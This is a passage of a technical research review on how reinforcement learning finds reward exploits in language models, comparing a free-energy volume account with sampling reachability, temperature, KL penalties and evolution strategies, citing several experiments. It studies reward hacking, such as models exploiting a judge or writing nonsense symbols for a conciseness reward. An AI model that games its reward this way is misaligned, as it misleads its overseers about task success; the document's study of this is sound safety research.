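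The timing of the switches does not match the formula quantitatively. Ideal versions of the phase 1 and phase 2b policies differ in regret by about 0.14, so n* is roughly 6,100 episodes, less than one update. A line that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs puts the switch at about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. On their line, the switch also comes later as α increases, although they note that a larger α gives the policy more reason to leave phase 1. The formula implies that a larger α makes the switch earlier if the coefficients stay the same.

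Some of the mismatch comes from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles δG and lowers the critical size, but leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged. The general version of the theory multiplies n by an adjustable constant, which could correct for differences of scale, but researchers would have to fit it to each type of training run. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions about gradient training as qualitative.

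The order of the phases is a better test because it does not depend on such a constant. Dividing F by log n gives G · n/log n + λ, which is a straight line in n/log n for each phase. The learner should be in the phase with the lowest line. Phase 2b should appear only if δλ/δG is smaller for the first switch than for the second. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) states the same condition for a small supervised network, where a curve of loss against λ through the successive phases must bend upward.

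With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, regret falls by about 0.14 at the first switch and 0.37 at the second for ideal versions of the policies. The ratios are then roughly 700 and 540, so the learner should go straight from phase 1 to phase 3. But 23 of the 25 networks passed through all three phases. The estimates of λ vary a lot between networks, but the first ratio is also larger on average in Elliott and colleagues' calculations for those 23 networks.

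Networks did skip phase 2b in other settings. None entered it with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, and only some did with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. The direction of this effect, at least, agrees with the formula. A higher γ reduces the penalty for slow routes, so leaving phase 1 for phase 2b gains less, while a higher α makes finding cheese outside the corner more valuable.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that complexity rises as regret falls. It does not test whether volume determines which of two exploits reinforcement learning finds, because the three policies earn different rewards, mostly appear in a fixed order, and do not exploit a flaw in the reward. A test would need two exploits with similar rewards and different volumes, and many runs to count how often training found each one.

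### Evidence from rival solutions and from exploits

The closest thing to such a test comes from supervised learning. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether brackets in a sequence were correctly nested. They left sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, out of the training data. A network could then fit the data either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets, and most learned to count.

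Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. Adding sequences that were almost nested raised it for the nesting solution and hardly changed it for counting. All 100 new networks they trained on the modified data learned to count. They intended a second set of examples to raise the coefficient for counting, but it lowered both coefficients, and the one for nesting fell more. More networks then learned nesting, and average accuracy on the left-out sequences rose from 31% to 50%.

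In both cases, the solution whose relative coefficient fell became more common. Since the two solutions classify every training example identically, a difference in final loss cannot explain the shift. But new examples also change the gradient at every training step, and this may have caused the shift even if volume had no effect.

The evidence on exploits in reinforcement learning concerns sharpness, meaning how quickly reward falls as the weights change. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often sit at sharp maxima of the reward. They trained a language model with half a billion weights on school mathematics problems, using a somewhat larger model as the judge. The gradient grew just as the trained model began to exploit the judge and the trained model's true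 performance collapsed. Penalizing large gradients, which steers training toward flatter regions, prevented the exploit.

If exploits are usually sharper than honest policies, a volume-based account would explain why they often appear late. However, the gradient can also grow because the policy has found something that raises its reward quickly, whatever the width of the region it is moving into. Ackermann and colleagues' proof also assumes Gaussian policies with continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and they do not rule out exploits in flat regions. Such an exploit would appear early according to the free energy formula, and a penalty on sharpness might not stop it.

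### From the posterior to gradient training

The theorem applies only if, among other conditions, no possible rollout earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. A card game breaks this condition if even the best player wins only half the time, because every win then earns more than the best average. The condition holds when actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent an optimal policy. Writing an answer has fixed consequences, since each token is added to the text. But a language model gives every output some probability, so it can only come close to a policy that never errs.

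Near a local minimum that is not the best policy overall, the theorem also requires the mean-square noise in a single rollout's estimate of the difference in regret to shrink at least in proportion to the difference itself. Elliott and colleagues say that this needs checking case by case. This condition matters for exploits because an honest policy that earns less than an exploit is at best a minimum of this kind. The theorem also requires the policy to be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series can describe it around every point. The gridworld network has ReLU units, which are not analytic at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

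Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes the Gibbs posterior, not the weights that gradient training produces. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open problem. The supervised theory they extended to rewards already had this gap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes that theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

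*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise in supervised learning, among weights that already minimize the loss. The noise tends to move the weights toward places where they can vary in more directions without raising the loss. Something similar may be happening in phase 3 of the gridworld, where the estimated coefficient slowly declined although the policy hardly changed. However, this movement is between versions of one solution, whereas reward exploits differ from one another in behaviour.

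Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare SGD late in training to a fluid spreading through porous rock. They find that, within a region, the distribution of weights settles into a modified form of the Bayesian posterior, with more probability in some places because SGD cannot reasonably reach others. They derive this for large batches and a fixed supply of examples, and on-policy training has no such fixed supply.

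## How policy-dependent data break the link between volume and reachability

With fixed prompts and a fixed judge, expected reward is a fixed function of the weights, even though the policy keeps changing which rollouts it learns from. Each exploit's region in parameter space also keeps the same volume throughout training.

The landscape of the loss that training software computes from collected rollouts does change, because each policy update changes the distribution of the data, as *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) points out. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared such a loss with the true reward on a simulated walking robot. At the sample sizes researchers normally use, the loss became a much worse guide to the true reward as training progressed.

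On-policy sampling does not change the expected-reward landscape, but it determines which slopes in that landscape a run can detect. Suppose that "{" would earn full reward and that the policy writes it once in a million answers. Expected reward slopes very gently upward toward "{", but a batch of 256 answers almost never contains a "{", and without one the estimated gradient does not reflect the reward it would earn. Volume describes the whole landscape, including parts that a run cannot learn about because its rollouts never reveal them.

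### Why a rare exploit takes off late

The smallest model of this has a single logit, z. The policy writes the exploit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise makes an honest attempt that earns nothing. If the exploit earns r on average, expected reward is r · p, and its slope with respect to z is r · p(1 − p). Gradient training in small steps therefore moves the logit at the rate

dz/dt = r · p(1 − p)

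where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. The factor p is how often the policy produces the exploit, and r · (1 − p) is how much each appearance raises z on average.

The probability itself changes at the rate p(1 − p) · dz/dt, which is about r · p² while p is small. This means that 1/p falls at the constant rate r, so an exploit with starting probability p₀ becomes common after a time of about

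t ≈ 1 / (r · p₀)

With r = 1 and p₀ = 0.001, the exact time for the exploit to reach a probability of one half is 1,013. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, it is about a million. The exploit's probability takes half of this time to double and 90% of it to grow tenfold, so the reward would look flat for a long time and then rise suddenly.

The product r · p₀ is the exploit's exposure, meaning its expected reward per rollout. Halving the judge's acceptance rate delays onset exactly as much as halving the starting probability, and the onset times that Lyu and colleagues measured closely follow this inverse relationship with exposure.

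Supervised training on examples of the exploit would be far quicker than reinforcement learning. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found that the logit rises at the rate 1 − p under supervised training, without the additional factor p that slows reinforcement learning. Starting from a probability of 10⁻⁶, the exploit would reach one half after a time of about 15 instead of a million. The region of parameter space in which the policy uses the exploit is the same in both cases, so its volume cannot account for this difference of more than 60,000-fold.

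Schaul and colleagues traced the extra factor to the policy's control over its own data. In their small test problem, on-policy training often stalled on long plateaus. The plateaus disappeared when the data came from a uniformly random policy, even though the reward for each action had not changed.

Such plateaus are another possible explanation for stages of learning like those in the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues. A mouse that has learned to move only up and left rarely tries the moves down and right that it needs to reach cheese elsewhere. This may be why its last switch of strategy came late, regardless of the better strategy's volume.

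The starting probabilities matter even if training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With these two probabilities swapped and the landscape unchanged, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. If the highest-reward action is an exploit and the second-best is another exploit or an honest strategy, a run with limited iterations could end with either, depending on which was more probable at the start.

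### Groups of eight and exploits that never appear

GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage, which partly offsets the factor p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates by how much. In the one-logit model with an exploit that the judge always accepts, a group of G answers containing k exploits changes z in proportion to √(k(G − k)) / G. In very large groups this averages √(p(1 − p)), so the wait for a rare exploit would be only about 2/√p₀, or 2,000 instead of a million for p₀ = 10⁻⁶.

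Groups of eight do not come close to that. When the exploit is rare, practically every group that contains it contains it once. This happens with probability 8p, and the resulting change is √7/8, so the mean update is

8p · √7/8 = √7 · p ≈ 2.65p

The update is still proportional to p. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the wait by a factor of 2.65, from a million to about 380,000, but the wait still scales with 1/p₀. Square-root scaling would require a group large enough to contain the exploit fairly often, which takes on the order of 1/p answers.

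These are averages over many imaginary runs. In a real run, the exploit either appears among the rollouts or doesn't, and the chance that it never appears in N rollouts is (1 − p)^N. The next table gives this chance for the 76,800 rollouts in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs:

| Probability of the exploit per answer | Expected appearances | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 76.8 | about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |
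| 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 | about 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 | about 93% |

Between the last two rows, an exploit goes from almost certain to appear to almost certain not to appear. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, which is often too optimistic. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that a group that lacks a rare rewarded output can still update the policy, and can move probability away from that output.

A policy that is already good at a task can lose an exploit before ever sampling it. Suppose the policy has one logit each for honest successes, honest failures and the exploit. In a group with no exploit, GRPO raises the success logit, lowers the failure logit by the same amount, and leaves the exploit logit unchanged. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the exploit becomes rarer whenever successes are more common than failures.

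Appearing a few times is not enough for an exploit to become common either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a behavior must appear. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which, for example, a key opens a chest. The key sometimes fails by chance, and in a few games only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures, switching tools was more likely to succeed than trying the key again. They controlled how likely the model was to switch by varying how often the training games showed it. They then applied a form of GRPO for 102,400 attempts. Switching was not an exploit, but the update depends only on the reward, so the same mechanism applies to exploits.

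Of 210 runs, 53 learned the switch on all nine tested rules, 138 on none, and only 19 on some. When the switch made up one in 23 of the relevant decisions in the training games, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it made up one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn a switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated before training. With about 10 such groups, a run had a one in ten chance of learning the switch. The chance was even with 35 groups and nine in ten with 80. The exact threshold is specific to their games and training settings. For the switch that had failed at one in 232, they increased the budget four- and eightfold, and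 15 of 20 runs then learned it, compared with a predicted 15.1.

Even if the free energy formula also predicts a threshold in the amount of training, it counts rollouts without regard to how they are grouped. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16 and only one in ten with groups of 256, although the large groups contained about as many attempts that found the hammer. The larger groups covered fewer problems, so the policy had fewer separate groups in which it could learn from a success. The regret function and the volume of every solution were the same in all of these runs.

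Training normally reinforces only what the policy samples, but a habit learned in one setting can carry over to another. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of switching while training on the other rules. A policy might likewise start with one empty opener, such as "Solution", and carry the habit over to "Thought process:" without having sampled it before. The relevant probability in the table is therefore that of the whole family of behaviours that the network learns together. Which behaviours belong to a family depends on which weights they share, so geometry still matters, but through shared slopes rather than volume.

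### A larger exploit that loses to a smaller one

An example with two weights shows how far volume and reachability can diverge. Suppose that exploit A works on one kind of prompt and exploit B on another, and that each always earns a reward of 1. Their logits are

z_A = θ_A and z_B = θ_B − 3

and an exploit's region is the set of weights for which its logit is above zero, so that the policy uses it more than half the time. If both weights start out with a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then A's region has a probability of 0.5. B's region requires θ_B to be above 3 and has a probability of only 0.00135. A's region thus has about 370 times the volume of B's.

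Now suppose pretraining has left the policy with z_A = −13.8 and z_B = −6.9, so that it samples A with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and B with a probability of about 10⁻³. By the formula for dz/dt, B reaches a probability of one half after a time of about 1,000, and A after nearly a million. In 76,800 rollouts on each kind of prompt, B should appear about 77 times, while A would not appear at all in 93% of runs. Almost every run that finds either exploit therefore finds B, even though volume favours A by a factor of 370.

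| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Volume under the standard normal distribution | 0.5 | 0.00135 |
| Starting probability per answer | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Time to reach a probability of one half | about 985,000 | about 1,000 |

The two exploits in this example do not affect each other, but in a real network they share weights, which can put A at a further disadvantage. Schaul and colleagues studied two behaviours that each have their own weight and also share one, which helps one behaviour and hurts the other. While both are rare, the rarer one becomes even rarer if it is less than half as common as the other. If A and B shared a weight in this way, A's logit would fall by half as much as B's rose. By the time B reached a probability of one half, its logit would have risen by 6.9 and A's would have fallen by about 3.45, making A about 30 times rarer than at the start.

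### Measuring volume around the starting weights

A proponent of the volume hypothesis could reasonably object to this example's use of the standard normal distribution. That distribution describes a network before pretraining, and weights as extreme as θ_A = −13.8 would almost never occur under it. Reinforcement learning starts from a particular pretrained model, so it makes more sense to measure volume around that model's weights, for example with a normal distribution centred on them.

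With a standard deviation of 5, the logit for A has a probability of about 0.003 of being above zero, and the logit for B has a probability of about 0.084. B's region now has about 29 times the volume of A's, so volume predicts the right order.

Researchers have measured local volumes of this kind in real language models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of pretrained models and counted how many of the altered copies did better on a task. The share was higher for larger models, across sizes from half a billion to 32 billion weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) explains that random noise is likely to find a behaviour only if the region that produces it is wide. These measurements concern skill at tasks, but the same procedure would work for an exploit by measuring the share of copies that regularly use it.

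Under this reply, however, the total volume that an exploit occupies in parameter space no longer predicts anything by itself, because the same region counts as large or small depending on which pretrained model it is measured from. The result also depends on the choice of standard deviation. B's advantage over A is a factor of about 10³¹ at a standard deviation of 1, but only 1.5 at 20. B stays ahead in this example, but predicting how often runs find each exploit would require a specific standard deviation, which the theory does not provide.

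Local volume also works here largely because it reflects the starting probabilities. If the noise is small, it shifts each logit roughly in proportion to the logit's gradient. For noise with standard deviation σ, the local volume of an exploit's region is then

Φ( z₀ / (σ · |∇z|) )

where z₀ is the starting logit, |∇z| is the length of its gradient with respect to the weights, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The starting logit is just the starting probability on another scale. When two exploits have equally long gradients, ranking them by local volume and ranking them by starting probability give the same result.

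Whether real noise acts this way depends on its size. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, compared noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with a linear approximation of this kind. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's most likely next token, but this fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured the share of improved copies at 0.005, though in other models, so their results may reflect more than simple shifts in the logits. Still, when Dufour and colleagues kept the weights fixed and added random numbers to the logits, they got most of the improvements that earlier work had credited to special regions of parameter space, though they do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

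When the gradients differ in length, local volume can again mispredict the order. If z_A = 10θ_A in the example and the starting logits stay the same, θ_A has to move only 1.38 to bring A's logit to zero, while θ_B still has to move 6.9. A therefore has the larger local volume for any standard deviation (0.39 against B's 0.084 when the standard deviation is 5), but B still takes off first.

The reason is that gradient training responds differently to the two quantities in the formula. A logit with a gradient of length |∇z| moves at the rate |∇z|² · r · p(1 − p), so the wait is about

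t ≈ 1 / (r · |∇z|² · p₀)

Making A's logit ten times as sensitive cuts its take-off time a hundredfold, from about 985,000 to about 9,850, but B still needs only about 1,000. Local volume depends on how far away the exploit is in parameter space, whereas take-off depends on how often the policy already produces it. That probability, p₀, shrinks exponentially as the logit falls, so the policy may almost never try an exploit that is nearby in parameter space.

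Centring the distribution on the starting weights does not fully repair the free energy formula either. Elliott and colleagues note that the starting distribution affects the free energy only through terms that do not grow with the number of rollouts, although these terms can matter early on. In the original example, with a standard deviation of 5, B starts with a fixed lead of about 3.4 in log odds. If A and B have the same local learning coefficient and A's reward is 0.001 higher, the formula implies that A would catch up after about 3,400 rollouts. In on-policy training, there is only about a 0.3% chance that A has appeared at all by then, so the policy has almost certainly had no opportunity to learn that A's reward is higher.

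### How the idealized learner treats behaviour that nobody has tried

The idealized learner can favour A without ever seeing it because of how it estimates regret from the rollouts of other policies. The weighting that Elliott and colleagues use for this is called importance weighting, and the estimate is

Gₙ(θ) = average of [ π(yᵢ; θ) / π(yᵢ; θᵢ) ] · g(yᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the weights that produced output yᵢ, and g(yᵢ) is the best achievable reward minus the reward yᵢ earned. The theorem behind the free energy formula requires that g is never negative, so the estimate can't go below zero. A policy can reach zero by never producing any of the outputs collected so far.

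Suppose that honest attempts at a hard problem always fail, although a reward of 1 is possible, and that the learner has seen 10,000 such failures. Another policy always writes one string of gibberish, which the policy in training would write once in a million answers. This gibberish policy has zero probability of producing any of the 10,000 failures, so its estimated regret is zero, the same as a perfect policy's. If the judge rejects the gibberish, the policy's true regret is 1.

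The estimate is still correct on average. About 1% of the time, the gibberish will appear once among the 10,000 rollouts. Its importance weight is then a million, so the estimated regret is a million divided by 10,000, or 100. In the other 99% of cases the estimate is 0, which makes the average about 1. But a learner with only one set of rollouts will most likely get an estimate of 0.

The posterior multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(−n · Gₙ). In this example, the factor is 1 for the gibberish policy and e^(−10,000) for the honest one. The learner therefore shifts almost all of the probability to policies that have not failed in the data, whether or not the judge would accept their outputs, because nothing in the data distinguishes an undiscovered exploit from useless text. GRPO would not update the policy on the same 10,000 rollouts, because their rewards are all equal.

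The posterior's optimism depends on measuring regret from the optimum. One could instead estimate expected reward with the same importance weights and subtract it from 1. The two methods agree on average, but the second gives the gibberish policy an estimated reward of 0 and therefore an estimated regret of 1, so the learner treats everything untried as worthless. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a related effect, in which the baseline does not change the average gradient in on-policy training but affects what the policy learns when the data come from other policies.

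Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, found the same kind of problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of past decisions, such as hospital records. They called it propensity overfitting. In one of their examples, the best possible policy earns 0 on average. In half the situations, a single action earns 1 and all others earn 0, and in the other half every action earns either −1 or −5. A policy that picks untested actions wherever the recorded ones earned nothing or less gets an estimated value of 1. The estimate is unbiased for any policy chosen in advance, but searching for the policy with the highest estimate exploits gaps in the data. Checking the result on separate data does not reliably help, because the new estimate can have the same flaw.

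Liu and colleagues solved much of the problem by allowing only actions recorded in similar situations. A similar limit on the idealized learner would stop it from favouring gibberish. But the exploits it favoured would then depend on what earlier policies had sampled as well as on regret and volume, so volume alone would no longer determine which of two exploits with the same reward it favoured.

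With enough data, the problem disappears even without such a limit. The theorem describes what happens as the number of rollouts grows indefinitely, so that every possible output appears many times. But it takes about three million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output at least once, 39 times as many as Lyu and colleagues used in each run.

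## Sampling temperature and the difference between noise in outputs and noise in weights

A policy's sampling settings affect how rare an output is, as do its weights. Changing one of these settings can make a one-in-a-million exploit a hundred times more common, even if the weights stay the same.

The best known of these settings is the temperature, T. The software divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities, so a token y with logit z_y has the probability

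p_T(y) ∝ exp(z_y / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between logits, which makes likely tokens more likely, and higher temperatures make rare tokens more common.

In the example with two exploits, A starts with a logit of −13.8 and B with −6.9, relative to an honest attempt. Temperature changes their probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B |
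|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻³ |
| 1.5 | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻² |

In 76,800 rollouts, B has a 93% chance of never appearing at T = 0.5, while even A should appear about eight times at T = 1.5. If the software also uses the temperature when it computes the gradient, the wait before an exploit takes off is about T² / (r · p_T). Raising T from 1 to 1.5 then shortens A's wait from about 985,000 to 22,000, while lowering T from 1 to 0.5 lengthens B's from 1,000 to 246,000.

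Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. The region of parameter space where A is the most likely output is therefore the same at every temperature, so its volume cannot explain differences between temperatures.

If we instead define the region by a lower threshold, such as using the exploit at least 5% of the time, its volume grows with temperature. But under a normal distribution with standard deviation 5 around the starting weights, A's volume only doubles between T = 1 and T = 1.5, from 0.015 to 0.030, while the probability of sampling A rises a hundredfold.

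### Exploits that take several tokens

Temperature acts on each token separately, so its effects multiply over an answer. Suppose an exploit needs five tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1% at T = 1. The exploit then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. At T = 1.5, each token has a probability of about 4.5%, which makes the exploit about 1,800 times more likely.

The same multiplication can make a long exploit rarer at a high temperature. Suppose an exploit begins with a token of probability 0.001 and continues with 100 tokens of probability 0.99 each. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 makes the opening token ten times more common, but each later token's probability falls to about 0.955, and the probability of sampling all 100 drops from 37% to 1%. The whole exploit becomes 3.6 times rarer. A one-token exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁴ at T = 1 is less common than the long exploit at that temperature,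 but about 21 times more common than it at T = 1.5. Temperature can therefore change which of two exploits a run is likely to sample first, as well as how soon.

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested their models with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If a training run used these settings in the example, the probability of the honest attempt alone would exceed 95%, so the sampler would discard both A and B. Neither exploit would then appear in any rollout, even though their regions in parameter space would be as large as before.

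As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. GRPO cannot learn this way, because all the answers in a group would be identical and earn the same reward.

### How training changes what the policy samples later

Even with fixed sampling settings, training changes how varied the policy's outputs are. A common measure of this variety is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one output has all the probability. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, quote an approximation for a policy with a separate logit for each output:

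ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p · A)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the covariance is over outputs sampled from the policy. Entropy falls when likely outputs tend to have positive advantages, as happens when training reinforces honest answers that are already common. Reinforcing a rare exploit raises entropy until the exploit becomes common.

If training doubled every gap between logits, sampling at T = 1 would give the same probabilities as sampling from the original policy at T = 0.5. B's probability would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. A policy trained for a long time on problems it can solve honestly may therefore become less likely to find an exploit later.

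Ba and colleagues observed a similar narrowing with correct answers. They trained three models on school mathematics problems, then measured how often at least one of 32 sampled answers to a problem was correct. On a set of difficult science questions, GRPO training raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 33.3% to 34.8% but lowered its 32-answer score from 89.4% to 85.4%. Across models and benchmarks, the GRPO-trained model scored below the starting model with both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. In a harder training set-up, the average 32-answer score rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, so the loss is not inevitable.

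*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation in which reward rises during training at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of sampled answers. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. When every sampled answer earns the same reward, the equation predicts no further progress, even if an exploit that the policy no longer samples would earn more.

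A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy, usually the starting model. It subtracts β times the KL divergence between the two from the expected reward. In the one-logit model, the logit then moves at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [r − β(z − z₀)]

where z₀ is the starting logit. At first z equals z₀, so the penalty does nothing to delay an exploit's early growth. It matters later, because the logit stops rising at z₀ + r/β. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the logit can rise by 10. This lets B reach a probability of about 96% but holds A at about 2%. So the penalty favours exploits that the starting model already produces more often, regardless of their volume. It can also keep a rare exploit available, because it pulls the exploit's probability back up when other training has pushed it below its starting value.

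If every batch that contains an exploit raises its probability by the usual clipping limit, a factor of 1.2, going from 10⁻⁶ to one half takes 72 such batches. With a limit of 1.28, it takes 54. An output that already has a probability of 0.9 never reaches the 1.2 limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, so the limit holds back rare outputs more than common ones. Hayes and colleagues list a tight upper limit among the causes of narrowing. They note that raising the limit or periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one lets the policy explore more widely.

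### Searching with noise in the weights

These settings matter because GRPO explores by sampling different outputs from one set of weights. Evolution strategies explore by changing the weights instead. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train language models with billions of weights.

Each iteration starts from the current weights θ. The algorithm draws N random vectors ε₁ to ε_N, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and makes N copies of the model with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy answers the training prompts with greedy decoding and receives an average reward Rᵢ. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the N copies and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a score Zᵢ. It then updates the weights to

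θ + (α / N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α is the learning rate. The weights thus move toward copies that scored above average and away from the others. The algorithm does not need to compute gradients through the network. Earlier work with much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more copies, but Qiu and colleagues used only 30.

Apart from the scaling of the rewards, the average update follows the gradient of

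F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

where F is the expected reward and the average is over the random noise. Suppose a copy earns 1 if the exploit is its most likely output and 0 otherwise. F_σ is then the share of noisy copies that land in the exploit's region, which is the region's local volume under a normal distribution around the current weights. So in this case, evolution strategies climb toward weights around which the exploit has a larger local volume.

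With only 30 copies, the algorithm can still miss an exploit. In the original version of the two-exploit example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 puts 8.4% of copies in B's region, so there is about a 93% chance that at least one of 30 copies uses B. With a standard deviation of 1, the share is about 3 in a trillion, so the copies' rewards would almost never contain any information about B.

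### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on a task with an obvious exploit. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for conciseness but none for correctness. The training set had only two prompts, which asked for the sum 3 + 5 and whether penguins can fly. They then tested the models on eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is.

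Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO and evolution strategies four times at every setting, for 1,000 iterations per run. Both methods generated 30 answers per prompt in each iteration. For GRPO, they kept the learning rate fixed and tested a KL penalty weight of 0 and ten weights from 0.01 to 1. For evolution strategies, they tested three noise levels without a KL penalty.

With KL weights of 0 and 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers of nonsensical symbols. Higher weights prevented this, and evolution strategies never produced such answers. The table shows the settings with the highest rewards, with standard deviations in brackets. The averages exclude the models that used the exploit.

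| Method and setting | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL weight 0 | 0.867 (0.054) | 0.861 (0.614) | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 (0.060) | 1.354 (0.873) | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 (0.038) | 1.591 (0.811) | None |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 (0.062) | 1.384 (1.187) | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 (0.004) | 0.274 (0.096) | None |
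| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 (0.008) | 0.813 (0.212) | None |

Evolution strategies reached a similar or higher reward without the exploit, but only compared with GRPO models that also did not use it. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs did. Twelve runs are also too few to show that evolution strategies are immune. If the risk is the same at all three noise levels, zero cases in twelve runs are compatible with a risk of up to about 22% per run, at 95% confidence. The runs lasted only 1,000 iterations and used two prompts, so they provide little evidence about exploits that take longer to appear.

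### Poor neighbours and other explanations

One of Qiu and colleagues' explanations relies on local volume. Evolution strategies maximize the average reward of a cloud of models, whereas GRPO maximizes that of a single model. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that exploits the reward usually has few high-reward models around it, so moving the cloud there would do little to raise its average reward.

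Later results from the same laboratory complicate this argument. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sudoku and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with σ = 0.001. The model kept improving even during long periods when all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the model itself. Late in the Sudoku run, copies at this noise level typically scored several standard deviations below the central model. Evolution strategies can therefore reach a solution without good neighbours.

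The method worked because some copies were less bad than others. Dailey and colleagues tested 300 directions with different amounts of noise and found that those that did relatively well with a lot of noise also tended to do relatively well with little. With σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies beat the central model, but training progressed much more slowly.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Suppose a nonsense solution earns 1.0 but copies with noise added to their weights average only 0.6, while a concise, correct solution earns 0.92 and its noisy copies average 0.85. Evolution strategies would favor the correct solution because its noisy copies earn more on average. Measuring the rewards of noisy copies of a GRPO model that writes nonsense would show whether the real exploit also loses this much reward under weight noise.

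Researchers also disagree about whether evolution strategies favour flat regions. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary evolution strategies tend to end in sharp ones. Average accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.97% to 78.27% with an added step designed to find flatter regions. This fits the paper's claim, although accuracy does not measure sharpness.

Qiu and colleagues also point to token noise. GRPO samples every token, so it can produce a nonsensical symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. With greedy decoding, a copy of the model with noisy weights writes the symbol only if the noise has made it the most likely token. This could explain the experiment's result even if the exploit occupied a wide region of parameter space, because evolution strategies might never have tried the exploit. Researchers could check by recording whether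 any noisy copy wrote nonsense during training. If some copies did and the central model still avoided the exploit, token noise would not be the whole explanation.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of noise. Each copy of the model with noisy weights samples one answer token by token, and a gradient step similar to GRPO's then updates the central model. Running this method on the conciseness task would show whether noise in the weights still prevents the exploit when tokens are also sampled randomly.

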